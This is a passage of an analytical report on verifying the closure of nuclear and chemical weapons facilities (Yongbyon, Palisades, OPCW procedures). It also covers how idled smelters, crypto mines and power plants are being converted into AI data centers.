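At a decommissioned facility, inspectors may look around, collect environmental samples, use radiation detectors and apply seals. The state can ask for managed access, meaning arrangements to protect commercial secrets or information that could help others make weapons, or to meet safety and security requirements. It cannot use these arrangements to stop inspectors from doing what they need to do. If a state cannot provide access to some other kinds of location, the Protocol lets it try to satisfy the IAEA by other means, but it does not have that option for decommissioned facilities.

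Rosenthal and colleagues list constitutional limits on access among the major issues in the 1996 and 1997 negotiations. Such limits could be a greater problem at dormant sites with large power connections, because many of these sites belong to private companies that never agreed to work in a regulated industry.

In a state without a Protocol, the IAEA has no complementary access, and its other options are much weaker. If it considers the state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, which may include places inspectors do not usually visit. But it must first consult the state, and it needs the state's agreement for the additional access. The state must still declare any decision to build a new nuclear facility, and would presumably have to declare a rebuilt one too. However, a state rebuilding in secret would not declare it, and the IAEA would have no simple way to check.

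The final determination is therefore a bigger step in states without a Protocol in force. A Protocol would let inspectors return to check a disabled pump they were slightly unsure about, so without one the Agency has good reason to insist that the pump be removed.

### How much work closed plants create

Wagman counted more than 200 permanently stopped facilities, and Faucett and Finch, of Sandia National Laboratories, estimated that nearly a quarter of safeguarded facilities were not operating. The two figures measure slightly different things, because Wagman's count excludes plants that are idle for a long refit and may include some that are already decommissioned.

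Inspecting plants that are already empty takes a modest amount of work. If two inspectors visited each of 200 such plants once a year, and each visit took three days including travel, the total would be 1,200 inspector-days. Five or six full-time inspectors could manage that, though others would have to examine the paperwork and analyze the samples. The actual workload is likely to be higher because many plants that have stopped operating still contain fuel, and dismantling can require several visits a year.

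Faucett and Finch report that the IAEA is putting more effort into these facilities, but they were concerned that too few people know both safeguards and decommissioning. While arranging training for a young specialist, they found courses on each subject but none on safeguards during decommissioning. The IAEA's research plan of January 2018 had already called for guidelines for facilities under decommissioning, and the Agency has since issued general guidance to states.

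*Enhancing Efficiency of Safeguards at Facilities that are Shutdown or Closed-Down* (2016), from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, examines whether the IAEA could optimize its existing approaches to these plants, including those under decommissioning. The IAEA could spend any time it saved on other verification. Stern and Moran also recommended ways to improve efficiency.

*Considerations for Safeguards Implementation in the Post-Operational Facility Life Cycle*, the Oak Ridge paper, covers states as well as individual plants. It discusses whether a state's circumstances should influence a facility's status, and how closing a plant or disabling its equipment should affect the effort the IAEA spends on safeguards in that state.

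This is part of a longer shift in the IAEA's methods. The Safeguards Criteria, which the Agency developed between 1988 and 1995, set the frequency and intensity of checks by the type of plant and the kind and amount of material. They assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. Since the early 2000s, the IAEA has been developing separate approaches for individual states, and Cooley and Moran, of the Y-12 complex, note that taking a state's characteristics into account is a long-standing practice. The IAEA now uses six factors:

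- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about the state
- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
- the quality of its national or regional system for accounting for nuclear material
- the IAEA's ability to use particular measures there, such as sending data from the plant electronically
- the state's cooperation
- the IAEA's past experience in the state.

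The IAEA analyzes acquisition paths to plan its work in states with comprehensive agreements. An acquisition path is a series of steps by which a state could obtain enough nuclear material in metal form for a weapon. In one example from the glossary, the state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared facility, and converts the plutonium to metal at an undeclared location.

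Suppose the second step would take place in a closed-down reprocessing plant. If the plant's chopping machine, dissolvers and extractors are intact, the state could start reprocessing fairly soon after diverting the fuel. If the operator has destroyed the dissolvers, the state must first build new ones, which gives inspectors more time to notice. The IAEA could then reasonably visit less often, even before the plant is decommissioned. It could also visit less often if the equipment were intact but the state had no spent fuel to divert.

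Missing equipment seems a better basis for reducing visits than the state's wider capabilities, though those are still a reason to adjust the schedule. Once a crew has cut up the dissolvers, the state needs time to replace them whatever else happens. Its other capabilities can change more quickly, for example if it imports spent fuel or starts up a new reactor, and the IAEA would have to notice in time to increase its visits. A state with advanced industry might also replace missing equipment sooner, which would justify closer attention to some countries with excellent records. The analysis deliberately leaves out judgments about a state's intentions, but governments may still take the extra visits as an accusation.

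### When inspectors cannot reach the equipment

These checks require inspectors to see the equipment, which they often cannot do at Fukushima Dai-ichi in Japan, where three reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. Those reactors still contain melted fuel, so they do not yet qualify for decommissioned status. Even after the fuel is removed, the IAEA would normally have to confirm the condition of every item on the equipment list, and many of those items are in places too radioactive to visit.

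In *Determination of 'Decommissioned for Safeguards Purposes' of the Post-Accident Facilities at Fukushima* (2023), Murray, Horton and colleagues at the IAEA's regional office in Tokyo look for a way to reach that determination without full access. They propose to consider together the equipment systems that a reactor needs to operate, instead of relying on a visit to each item.

A reactor needs separate systems to hold the fuel in the right arrangement, control the chain reaction and carry away the heat. If inspectors establish that at least one of these systems is beyond practical repair, a pump in an inaccessible basement matters much less, because it would be of little use without that system. This standard is looser than the usual one, which requires evidence about every listed item, but inspectors can still use it to judge whether the plant could run again.

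At a normal plant, inspectors can examine a room and seal it before it becomes too radioactive to enter. They couldn't do this at Fukushima because of the accident, so evidence from the worst areas may have to come from the operator's own robots and cameras. The IAEA would then need some way to confirm where and when the pictures were taken, and that they showed the right equipment.

Fukushima is a relatively easy case because the radiation that keeps inspectors out also prevents anyone from secretly repairing the reactors. If a state kept inspectors out of an undamaged plant by citing military secrecy or a safety risk they could not verify, its own workers might still be able to go in.

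## How lasting a closure is

An owner with enough time and money can repair or replace almost any machine, so when the IAEA finds that equipment is inoperable, it is in effect judging how long the owner would need to get it running again. North Korea partly disabled its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon and later restarted it. The owner of the Palisades power reactor in Michigan is bringing it back after starting to decommission it. Governments that once made chemical weapons had to close their plants under detailed rules, then destroy or convert them.

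### Seals and disablement at Yongbyon

The Yongbyon reactor generates only about 5 megawatts of electricity, but its spent fuel contains plutonium, which a reprocessing plant in the same complex can extract. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze both in return for energy aid, and international monitors watched them for eight years. After the United States and its partners stopped a shipment of fuel oil, North Korea expelled the monitors, broke the seals and restarted the reprocessing plant, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). The sealed plant was still complete, so North Korea could restart it with little difficulty once the monitors had gone.

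*North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* describes the next, more ambitious agreement, which North Korea and five other governments reached in February 2007. It had two phases. In the first, North Korea would shut down plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil. In the second, it would disable the plants and declare all its nuclear activities in exchange for more energy aid and relief from some US sanctions.

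North Korea's shutdown went quickly. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, recorded in slides from August 2007 that the IAEA finished its sealing and verification on 10 August. The slides, on the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies website, describe the fuel plants as being on monitored standby and "readily reversible". North Korean officials spoke of degrees of disablement and expected something in return for each step that would be harder to undo.

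Disablement had no settled definition. The term had only recently come into wide use, so the U.S. Institute of Peace set out to define it in *Disabling DPRK Nuclear Facilities*, a working paper from the time of the negotiations. After a visit in early 2008, Hecker reported that the working definition was to make a restart more difficult but not impossible. Lewis (2008), in *Hecker on Disablement*, reprinted the 12 disablement actions as Yongbyon's officials defined them.

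| Plant | Action | Status on 14 February 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel fabrication | Remove and store three tanks for dissolving uranium ore concentrate | Done |
| Fuel fabrication | Remove and store seven uranium conversion furnaces | Done |
| Fuel fabrication | Remove and store two metal casting furnaces and eight lathes | Done |
| Fuel fabrication | Bag nearly five tons of uranium oxide powder, with IAEA monitoring | Done |
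| Reactor | Cut and remove parts of the secondary cooling pipes outside the building | Done |
| Reactor | Remove the wooden interior of the cooling tower | Done |
| Reactor | Discharge 8,000 spent fuel rods | Unfinished |
| Reactor | Remove and store the control rod drives | Waiting for the fuel |
| Reprocessing | Cut a cable and remove the drive of the trolley that brings in spent fuel | Done |
| Reprocessing | Cut two of the four steam lines | Done |
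| Reprocessing | Remove the crane and door actuators that let fuel in | Done |
| Reprocessing | Remove the drives of the machines that cut open the fuel | Done |

Ten of the 12 actions were complete within a few months, but the two unfinished actions were both at the reactor. North Korea deliberately slowed the discharge of the fuel, and the control rod drives could not be removed until all the fuel was out.

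The actions on the list were also mild. Four put the removed equipment into storage, and none required destroying a machine. The cuts at the reactor were to the secondary cooling loop, outside the building. The Nautilus Institute's *First technical steps for North Korean denuclearization* had argued that the reactor could not run once its control rod system and primary cooling system were destroyed, but the 12 actions left the primary system alone and would only have put the control rod drives in storage. Another option was to plug the reactor's 810 fuel channels. According to an article in the Daily NK, a news outlet that covers North Korea, this was technically fairly easy, but North Korea was unlikely to accept it.

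In June 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower. PBS (2008) reported that Sung Kim, a US State Department official who attended, called this "a very important step in the disablement process". It was the easiest step for outsiders to see, but workers had already stripped the tower's interior, and a reactor beside a river can be cooled in other ways.

### How Yongbyon restarted

The IAEA lost all access in April 2009, and before the end of that month North Korea announced that it had begun reprocessing the discharged fuel. North Korea had completed all four actions at the reprocessing plant more than a year earlier. No inspector was there to confirm the announcement, but if it was accurate, those actions delayed reprocessing by a few weeks at most once North Korea had decided to resume.

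The reactor stayed idle for longer. In April 2013 North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor, and by the end of August satellite pictures showed steam rising beside the turbine hall. North Korea cooled the reactor with water from the nearby Kuryong River instead of rebuilding the cooling tower.

The reactor had then been shut down for about six years, but the five months between the announcement and the appearance of steam are a better guide to how long the repairs took. Work may have begun before the announcement, so the repairs could have taken longer. Fuel may have been a greater obstacle than the cooling system. In slides from 2007, Hecker estimated that North Korea would need up to a year to machine one reactor load from its stored rods, and he made that estimate before workers removed the lathes from the fuel plant.

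Since 2009 the IAEA has had to monitor the reactor through satellite images and public information. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023) summarizes the IAEA's findings for the year to August 2022. The reactor discharged cooling water, a sign that it was running, throughout the year except for short periods in September 2021 and March 2022. The steam plant that serves the reprocessing building ran intermittently for several months in 2022, but this was consistent with waste treatment or maintenance.

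Remote observation can therefore show that a large machine is giving off heat, but often not what the machine is doing. The steam in 2013 also appeared only when the reactor was starting or had already started, whereas someone inside the building could have seen the repairs months earlier.

### Palisades and the cost of a restart

The record for Palisades is much fuller, because the owner had strong legal incentives to do the work openly. The plant is an 805-megawatt pressurized water reactor on Lake Michigan that began commercial operation in 1971. Its owner, Entergy, closed it on 20 May 2022, although its license ran until 2031. Workers removed the fuel from the reactor within weeks, and the license passed to Holtec, which had bought the plant to decommission it.

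Holtec began dismantling the plant but soon changed its mind. It had taken no irreversible steps, according to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). Michigan officials, who wanted to keep the jobs and the electricity, encouraged Holtec to reopen the plant and offered state money. No commercial reactor anywhere is known to have generated electricity again after decommissioning had begun.

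American rules had no ready-made process for reopening a closed reactor. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* shows that Holtec first wrote to the NRC about a restart in February 2023 and applied that September for an exemption from the rule that prevented it. The NRC granted the exemption on 24 July 2025, almost 22 months after the application, along with most of the license changes Holtec needed. Three environmental groups sued over the exemption, but a federal district court dismissed the case because only an appeals court can review such decisions. Palisades returned to operational status in August 2025, which allowed Holtec to receive fuel but did not mean that the reactor was ready to run.

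The steam generators caused the worst delay. In these large vessels, hot water from the reactor passes through thousands of narrow tubes and boils a separate supply of water into steam. An inspection in 2024 found problems with thousands of the tubes, which Michigan Public (2025) called a significant setback. Power Technology's *Holtec's Michigan nuclear plant set for restart* traces the repairs to a failure to follow standard maintenance procedures during the shutdown. Some of the damage was therefore an unintended result of leaving the plant idle without proper care.

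A plant closed in a state of preservation still needs maintenance. To keep the option of a quick restart, its owner has to keep treating the water, turning the shafts and paying people who know the plant, and an inspector could look for signs of that work. An owner who has really given up on the plant will usually let the work lapse, and the plant will slowly become harder to restart.

Holtec repaired the old steam generators instead of replacing them, plugging some tubes and fitting sleeves inside others. In a grant application that the US Department of Energy turned down, it had put the cost of a new steam generator at about $510 million, the largest item on its list (ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2023). Holtec (2025) reported in August that the tube repairs were complete and that crews were cleaning the other side of the steam generators. Crews had also inspected the main generator's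 183-ton rotor and put it back.

To restart the Palisades nuclear plant, crews replaced parts of the reactor vessel head, cleaned radioactive deposits out of the primary cooling system, overhauled the turbine and installed a new machine for handling fuel, while operators retrained. In July 2026, World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026) reported that all the major projects were finished but more than 5,000 smaller tasks were left.

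Holtec had planned for the restarted Palisades plant to generate electricity by the end of 2025, then in early 2026. By July 2026 it gave no firm date, although its chief executive expected a restart before the end of the year, ahead of a contract to supply power by March 2027, according to Nuclear News' *Palisades* (2026). Fuel loading began at the end of August but stopped in September, when a fuel assembly tilted after the handling machine released it. Engineers took two weeks to design and build a machine to retrieve it.

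*Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported on 30 November that all 204 fuel assemblies were in the core and the vessel head was back in place. Holtec still had to test the control and safety systems, heat and pressurize the cooling system, start a chain reaction in the reactor and connect the generator to the grid. In October, *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year* (Combs, 2026) reported that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, had promised a restart by the end of the year.

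The U.S. Department of Energy's *Palisades* gives the federal loan as $1.52 billion. The American Nuclear Society's *Will Palisades be the “comeback kid”?* puts the total financing Holtec has secured at more than $3.1 billion. That figure overstates the cost of repairs because it appears to include about $1.3 billion in federal grants that help two electric cooperatives buy the plant's power.

Holtec's work at Palisades may be an imperfect guide to how quickly a state could restart a closed reactor. Holtec had to satisfy a safety regulator and was preparing the plant to run for decades. A government in a hurry for plutonium could skip the environmental review, the turbine and many of the 5,000 tasks. Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the three American restart projects are already spending too little on safety, so even Palisades may not show how long a thorough job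 would take. But Holtec also had generous public funding and many workers who had been at the plant for more than 20 years, which a state reviving a long-abandoned reactor might lack.

Palisades is evidence about engineering rather than IAEA inspections, because the United States has no duty to accept comprehensive safeguards and the decisions that shaped this case were the NRC's decisions about safety. The IAEA's categories would also have classified the plant differently from the American ones. Palisades would have counted as a shut-down facility throughout, because Holtec delayed moving the spent fuel out of the storage pool to support the restart. Inspectors using those categories would have kept full safeguards on the plant even after its owner announced its permanent closure, and the restart shows that this caution would have been justified.

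### Closing a chemical weapons plant

Yongbyon's disablement came from a bargain over one complex, and negotiators argued over each step. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, set general rules for every plant that had made chemical weapons. A state had to stop all activity at such a plant immediately, except the work of closing it, and finish closing it within 90 days. It had to begin destroying its plants within a year and finish within ten. Closure was meant to keep a plant idle until it was destroyed, while inspectors on site or instruments monitored it.

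The Convention's members adopted detailed procedures for closure in May 1997. OPCW's *Procedures for the Closure/Inactivation of CWPF* (1997), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, takes the Convention's five requirements in turn and gives examples of the minimum work that would meet each:

- Nobody may occupy the buildings except for agreed activities, so the owner cuts off and seals the utilities, seals every door that those activities do not need, and logs the use of the rest.
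- The owner disconnects production equipment from its utilities, seals its inlets and outlets, and disconnects the control circuits of powered valves and sensors, using tamper-resistant seals.
- The owner disables the building's special protective features, unless crews will need them for safety during destruction or conversion.
- The owner drains and decontaminates process equipment and filling machines, empties the storage tanks, and bolts solid plates called blind flanges over the openings. External water, electricity, sewage, steam and gas connections are shut down and sealed.
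- The owner interrupts rail, road and other routes for heavy transport, and disconnects and seals the pipelines leading out of the plant.

These rules apply whether the state plans to destroy the plant, convert it to peaceful use, or use it temporarily to destroy chemical weapons. They go further than the nuclear definition of a closed-down facility, which does not require disconnecting anything. They are also unusual in targeting electricity and road access, which any factory uses.

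Nearly all the minimum work is reversible. A crew could probably unbolt the flanges, reconnect the power and reopen the road within weeks if the equipment behind them was sound. A separate column of the procedures lists measures that would further reduce the risk, such as removing all the specialized equipment from the production area and dismantling the road and rail links. But these measures are only recommended, and the removed equipment would go into storage at a declared secure location.

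Iran objected that nobody had defined "secure location". It worried that a state might misuse dismantled equipment between the Convention's entry into force and the first inspection. The same objection applies to the furnaces and lathes in storage at Yongbyon. If the owner keeps a removed machine in working order, the owner needs only enough time to bring it back and reinstall it.

### Conversion to peaceful use

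The Convention allows a state to keep a former weapons plant for peaceful purposes only in "exceptional cases of compelling need". The member states decide on each request, on the recommendation of the OPCW's Executive Council, and set conditions. The converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other facility whose peaceful work does not involve Schedule 1 chemicals. Schedule 1 is the Convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents and mustard gas, which have few peaceful uses.

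This standard is useful because, unlike the nuclear one, it requires only that a plant's history give it no head start over other factories in making weapons. Proving that the plant could never make weapons again would be impossible, because it is full of ordinary pipes and tanks. The same test would suit a dormant powered site, because an inspector could compare its industrial hall with others.

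For ten years after the OPCW certifies that a chemical plant's conversion is complete, inspectors have unimpeded access to the plant at any time. They may take samples and observe every area, activity and piece of equipment, and the state must report each year on what the plant does. After that, the Executive Council decides what verification should continue. This is much more intrusive than complementary access to a decommissioned nuclear facility. The extra access makes sense because a converted plant is a working business, with staff and deliveries that could conceal a change of purpose, while a change would be easier to detect in an empty reactor hall.

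### Small facilities that close for good

The Convention also lets states make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals for purposes such as research and testing protective equipment. A state may operate one "single small-scale facility" and one other facility for protective purposes at any time, so a state that wants to replace either must close the old one first. The Convention has no specific procedure for such a closure. OPCW's *Guidelines for Verification of Cessation of Activities at Closed Schedule 1 Facilities* (2018) provides one.

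The state gives 180 days' notice before closing a facility. Within that time, inspectors make a final inspection of the records and the site to establish what has happened to the declared chemicals and, at a single small-scale facility, the declared equipment. After the closing date, the state stops sending declarations and the OPCW stops planning inspections. The state must declare any replacement facility at least 180 days before it begins operating. Inspectors must visit the replacement, and the Executive Council must approve an agreement on how they will inspect it.

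The obligations end by default on a date that the state itself has given, whereas a nuclear facility keeps its closed-down status until the IAEA is satisfied. Under the guidelines, a state that has not finished decommissioning by the final inspection may invite the OPCW back to confirm that the work is done, but it does not have to.

This procedure is probably acceptable for such small facilities. A state may hold no more than a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and the small reaction vessels in these laboratories are not hard to replace, so prolonged inspections of the old rooms would gain little time. The same procedure would be far too lenient for a large plant with rare equipment.

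### What removal bought in each case

The table compares these closures. The figures for chemical plants are estimates based on the nature of the work, and the others come from the events described above.

| Closure | Removed or destroyed | Disconnected, sealed or left in place | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon reprocessing plant, frozen in 1994 | Nothing essential | The whole plant, under seal | Months at most |
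| Yongbyon reprocessing plant, disabled in 2007–08 | Drives and actuators for handling and cutting fuel | The chemical process equipment | Weeks, by North Korea's account |
| Yongbyon reactor | Cooling tower and some outside pipes | Core and primary cooling system | About five months from the announcement |
| Palisades | Fuel from the core, but no equipment irreversibly | Most of the plant, some of it deteriorating | Nearly four years since Holtec first approached the NRC, and not yet complete |
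| Chemical weapons plant closed under the minimum procedures | Nothing essential | Utilities, pipes, doors and transport routes | Perhaps weeks |
| Chemical weapons plant after destruction or conversion | The features that gave it a head start | Possibly the building and ordinary services | About as long as starting from an ordinary factory |

Palisades took by far the longest to restart even though its owner had removed the least, but this is weak evidence against removal because much of the time went on licensing, financing and a safety standard that North Korea did not have to meet. The hardware delays came mostly from the steam generators, which are expensive and slow to replace. They held up a willing owner with government backing, while North Korea made up for the loss of a cooling tower at Yongbyon with little more than some piping to the river.

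A simple model fits these cases. For each missing or damaged item, an owner will choose the quickest of three remedies: repairing it, replacing it or finding a way to do without it. If crews can work on everything at once, the restart takes as long as the slowest item:

T = max<sub>i</sub> min(repair<sub>i</sub>, replace<sub>i</sub>, work around<sub>i</sub>)

Here T is the time to restart, and i runs over all the items the plant needs. The real time will be longer if the same few specialists have to do several of the jobs.

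On this model, disabling a dozen items that each take two weeks to restore delays a restart by about two weeks, while removing one item that takes two years to replace delays it by two years. That delay disappears if the owner has a spare, has stored the original, or has an easy substitute, as the river was for the tower. This is a good reason for the IAEA to consider whether buyers can easily obtain an item when it lists essential equipment. It also suggests that destroying the few items that take longest to replace matters more than making many minor cuts.

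A declaration adds nothing to T, and a seal adds only the minutes needed to break it. Their value is in the warning they provide. Inspectors can learn from a broken seal that a restart has begun, but only if they are still allowed into the site, and at Yongbyon they were not after 2002. Removing equipment that is slow to replace still delays a restart after inspectors have been expelled.

Inspections have to be frequent enough to detect a restart before it is finished. Inspectors who visited once a year would have several chances to notice a restart that took as long as the one at Palisades, but they could miss all of a five-month repair like the one at the Yongbyon reactor. If an owner could restart a plant in weeks, inspectors would need cameras, far more frequent visits or the removal of important equipment. The same reasoning would apply to removing a powered site from a list, because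 switching off the substation would do very little to delay a restart.

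## What dormant sites offer an AI data center and how fast they convert

Restarting a closed plant takes about as long as getting its slowest missing item. For a new AI data center, that item is usually electricity. A developer with enough money can build a data hall in about a year but may wait several years for a large grid connection. At a dormant site with power, a previous owner has already done much of that waiting. Old industrial sites often have large electrical loads that the utility has already approved, and The Energy Mag's *Alcoa Nears Sale of Idled Smelter to NYDIG* notes that these are increasingly hard for new projects to get.

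### What is left when the owner leaves

A grid connection depends partly on contracts. The owner needs permission from the utility or grid operator to draw a stated number of megawatts, and a contract to buy the electricity. Either can lapse while the wires stay up. When the New Madrid smelter in Missouri stopped in January 2024, its potlines, the long rows of cells in which an electric current produces the aluminum, could probably still have run. But the owner had failed to get a suitable new power contract, according to Bell's *From smelters to servers*. Alcoa, the largest American aluminum producer, shut down its smelter at Wenatchee in Washington State in 2015, but in 2018 it still paid $62.4 million under a contract for electricity from two hydroelectric projects.

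The permission may also be less useful to an AI company than its size in megawatts suggests. Alcoa's Tennessee smelter bought some of its electricity on interruptible terms, which let the supplier cut off that portion when power was short. Bitcoin miners often accept such terms because they lose little by switching off for an afternoon, but an AI company with a training run in progress would rather have a firm supply. The grid operator may also want to study the change of use, because a smelter draws a steady current, whereas thousands of chips on one training run can start and stop together.

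The transmission line is the hardest part to reproduce, since a new one may have to cross land belonging to hundreds of owners. The existing line usually stays in place, often because the utility owns it. It ends at a substation, where transformers reduce the voltage to a level the site can use. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and in 2025 American buyers typically waited two to four years for one. A smelter also has rectifiers, which turn alternating current into the direct current its cells need. A data center has little use for the rectifiers, but it may be able to keep the main transformers if they are not too old.

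A site's buildings matter less than its power connection. Crews had demolished Alcoa's smelter at Badin, North Carolina, by 2012, and Alcoa cleared its old Eastalco smelter in Maryland before selling the land for data centers (Alcoa, 2021). Smelting also leaves contamination. A cryptocurrency mine already has halls, but many are little more than sheds with fans, and AI servers use far more power per rack. The new tenant will normally want liquid cooling, backup generators and better fiber-optic links.

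The table shows typical cases. The waits are rough estimates for the United States, and a government could shorten most of them by putting one project ahead of all others.

| Part | Cryptocurrency mine | Smelter | Retired power plant | Wait for a new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to draw power | Yes, often interruptible | Sometimes, if the contract survives | Usually only a little, for the plant's own needs | One to several years |
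| Transmission line | Yes | Usually | Usually | About two years for a short link, ten or more for a long line |
| Substation and main transformers | Yes | Often, but aging | Yes, set up to send power out | Two to four years |
| Land and buildings | Land and basic halls | Land, with some contamination | Land, with some contamination | One to two years for a hall |
| Cooling | Mostly fans | Some water supply | Large water intake | Up to a year, plus any water permit |
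| Fiber | Basic | Little | Little | Months |

### Sending power out and taking it in

A retired power plant often has the largest lines of the three, but its owner usually has no right to draw much power from them. The plant's agreement with the grid operator allowed it to send power to the grid. Drawing a large amount requires a separate agreement because it burdens the network differently.

Suppose a 500-megawatt plant closes and a 500-megawatt data center opens in its place. The area loses 500 megawatts of supply and gains 500 megawatts of demand, so other plants must send it 1,000 megawatts more. The lines and transformers at the site can carry power in either direction, once engineers have changed the protective equipment and perhaps the voltage settings. The rest of the network may not be able to deliver that much on a hot evening with one line out of service. If it can't, the operator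 may have to reinforce lines far from the site.

The Greenidge power plant in upstate New York has hosted a bitcoin mine with more than 20,000 computers. Its owner, which has renamed itself Vulcan Infrastructure and Power, now wants to run a data center there. *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026) reports that the company is requesting another 200 megawatts from the grid. So even a site with a power plant and a working mine has to apply for more power.

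An owner can avoid much of this by generating electricity on site and feeding it straight to the data center. The owners of Homer City, a coal plant of nearly 1,900 megawatts in western Pennsylvania, closed it in 2023 and announced in April 2025 that they would build a gas-fired plant of about 4,500 megawatts there to supply a data center campus, with the first power due in 2027. The project reuses the old plant's land, water and grid lines, but all of its generating equipment has to be new. Its pace therefore depends on how soon the gas turbines arrive, and they too have a long waiting list.

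The former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, once drew more than 3 gigawatts and used 26 million gallons of water a day, according to AlCircle's *Kentucky's former aluminium smelter and uranium plant find new role*. The US Department of Energy plans a 1.8-gigawatt data center there, which, like Homer City, is an announced project. The mayor of Paducah says the electrical infrastructure is still available, but the plan also includes new gas-fired power plants, which suggests that the old lines don't guarantee enough electricity.

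Paducah is also the only site here in both halves of the comparison. A nuclear inspector would want to know whether the enrichment machinery could run again, but the AI developer needs none of it and would not mind if crews had cut it all up.

### Smelters for sale

Making aluminum takes so much power that people in the business call the metal "solid electricity". The United States had about 30 smelters making new aluminum in 1980, and only two companies, Alcoa and Century Aluminum, still run any. Electricity prices are much of the reason, according to 凤凰网's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Bloomberg. A new American smelter would need electricity at about $40 a megawatt-hour for decades to compete, by one think tank's estimate, while a data center can operate at about $115.

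Century's smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, stopped in 2022 because of high power costs, but it kept its 482-megawatt connection. Century sold the site in early 2026 for $200 million to TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company that now builds AI data centers. If a data center used the whole connection all year, the difference of $75 per megawatt-hour between those two electricity prices would come to about $317 million (482 × 8,760 hours × $75). The extra amount a data center could afford to pay for electricity each year is therefore more than TeraWulf paid for the site. At those prices, few good connections will probably stay idle for long.

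In July 2026 TeraWulf leased the future data center to Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, for 20 years. The lease covers 401 megawatts of computing equipment. No AI chips are running there yet. The first capacity is due in the second half of 2027 and all of it by early 2028, according to 钛媒体's *TeraWulf与Anthropic签署20年AI数据中心租约，合同收入约190亿美元*, a Chinese news item on the deal. *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* (Skibell, 2026) reports some opposition to the project.

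A bitcoin mine has operated in part of Alcoa's Massena East site, on the St. Lawrence River in New York, since 2017 or 2018, although people often describe the site as idle since Alcoa closed its last two potlines in 2014. New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026) says the mine has grown to more than four times its original size. The site can now take up to 435 megawatts. The mining firm NYDIG has asked for 200 more and wants to turn the whole site into a 635-megawatt data center, which would use about 70 percent of the power the nearby dam produces.

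Alcoa agreed in October 2026 to sell parts of the site to an unnamed buyer for data center development, for up to $315 million, according to Moadel (2026), in *Alcoa Gains 8%, United States Antimony Jumps 10% After Alcoa's Q3 Beat*. It is unclear whether anyone can build there soon, because New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state permits in July for data centers that use 50 megawatts or more. *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (2026), in Marcellus Drilling News, a gas industry newsletter that strongly opposes the pause, says the pause freezes the Massena project. The town board voted 3–2 in September against adding its own six-month moratorium, but it was still hearing comments at a meeting in early December, according to North Country Now's *Data center proposal finds moderate support*.

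The pause covers applications for "construction or expansion", so it is unclear whether it applies when a miner replaces its machines with AI servers in an existing hall. State officials would not tell Misdary whether the pause applied to Vulcan's plans for Greenidge. An AI agreement would face the same problem, since the outside of a converted mine might change very little.

Massena East is one of ten American sites that Alcoa is trying to sell for a total of $500 million to $1 billion over five years. Bell's account of each site shows that at least two were not smelters, although Bloomberg's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026) calls all ten former smelters. The site at Fort Meade, Florida, made aluminum fluoride, a chemical that smelters use, and the Copano site in Texas stores waste from an alumina refinery. Neither is likely to have a power supply close to a smelter's,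 so a list drawn up from company announcements would include some sites of no interest.

Production figures give a better first guess. Bell puts a smelter's consumption at 15 to 16 megawatt-hours per metric ton of aluminum, so its average power is roughly

P = annual tons × 15.5 ÷ 8,760 megawatts.

Alcoa's Intalco smelter in Washington State, which closed permanently in 2023, could make 279,000 tons of aluminum a year and would have needed about 490 megawatts. The Tennessee smelter could make 291,000 tons and would have needed about 515 megawatts, which is consistent with Bell's report that the smelter's own 366 megawatts of dams could not supply all its power. But the 84,000 tons of capacity that Massena East lost in 2014 would have needed only about 150 megawatts, about a third of what the site can take today. A potline that closed in 2013 explains some of the difference, and the later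 expansion for mining may explain more. An outsider could use old production records to find candidate sites, but would have to ask the utility how much power each site can actually take.

### From smelter to mine to AI

The former Alcoa smelter at Rockdale, Texas, has had a longer conversion. Alcoa began cutting production in 2008, closed the smelter permanently in 2017 and sold the site in 2021 for $240 million. Riot Platforms, a bitcoin mining company, runs a large mine there and later bought 200 acres outright. Riot has leased data center space to the chip designer AMD on a ten-year term, with an option to grow to 200 megawatts of computing equipment.

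In August 2026 Riot announced a second and larger lease, for 191 megawatts. Quasa's *Riot firma un contrato de IA por 9.100 millones* (2026) reports that the initial 20-year term ends in June 2048, so it presumably begins around mid-2028. Riot did not name the tenant, but Bloomberg has reported that it is Anthropic. A publicly traded company can therefore lease out enough power for more than 100,000 AI chips without telling the public who will use them.

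The Rockdale and Hawesville leases cost nearly the same, about $2.4 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment. Tenants seem to pay a going rate for a powered building, whether the site is an old smelter or a working mine.

Core Scientific, another company that began in bitcoin mining, agreed in July 2026 to supply AMD with about 530 megawatts at five sites in Texas, Georgia, Oklahoma and Alabama. According to ServerNews' *AMD станет крупным клиентом Core Scientific* (2026), a Russian report on the deal, two of the sites, of 185 and 32 megawatts, should start in the first half of 2027, and all five should be running by the end of 2028. Some of the five may be new buildings instead of converted mines, so the schedule is only a rough guide to how long a conversion takes.

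### The empty factory in Memphis

The fastest well-known conversion happened at a site few people would have put on a list of likely sites. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI took over an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, where Electrolux had made kitchen appliances. By xAI's count, it had 100,000 H100s running 122 days after it began work. It doubled that number in another 92 days.

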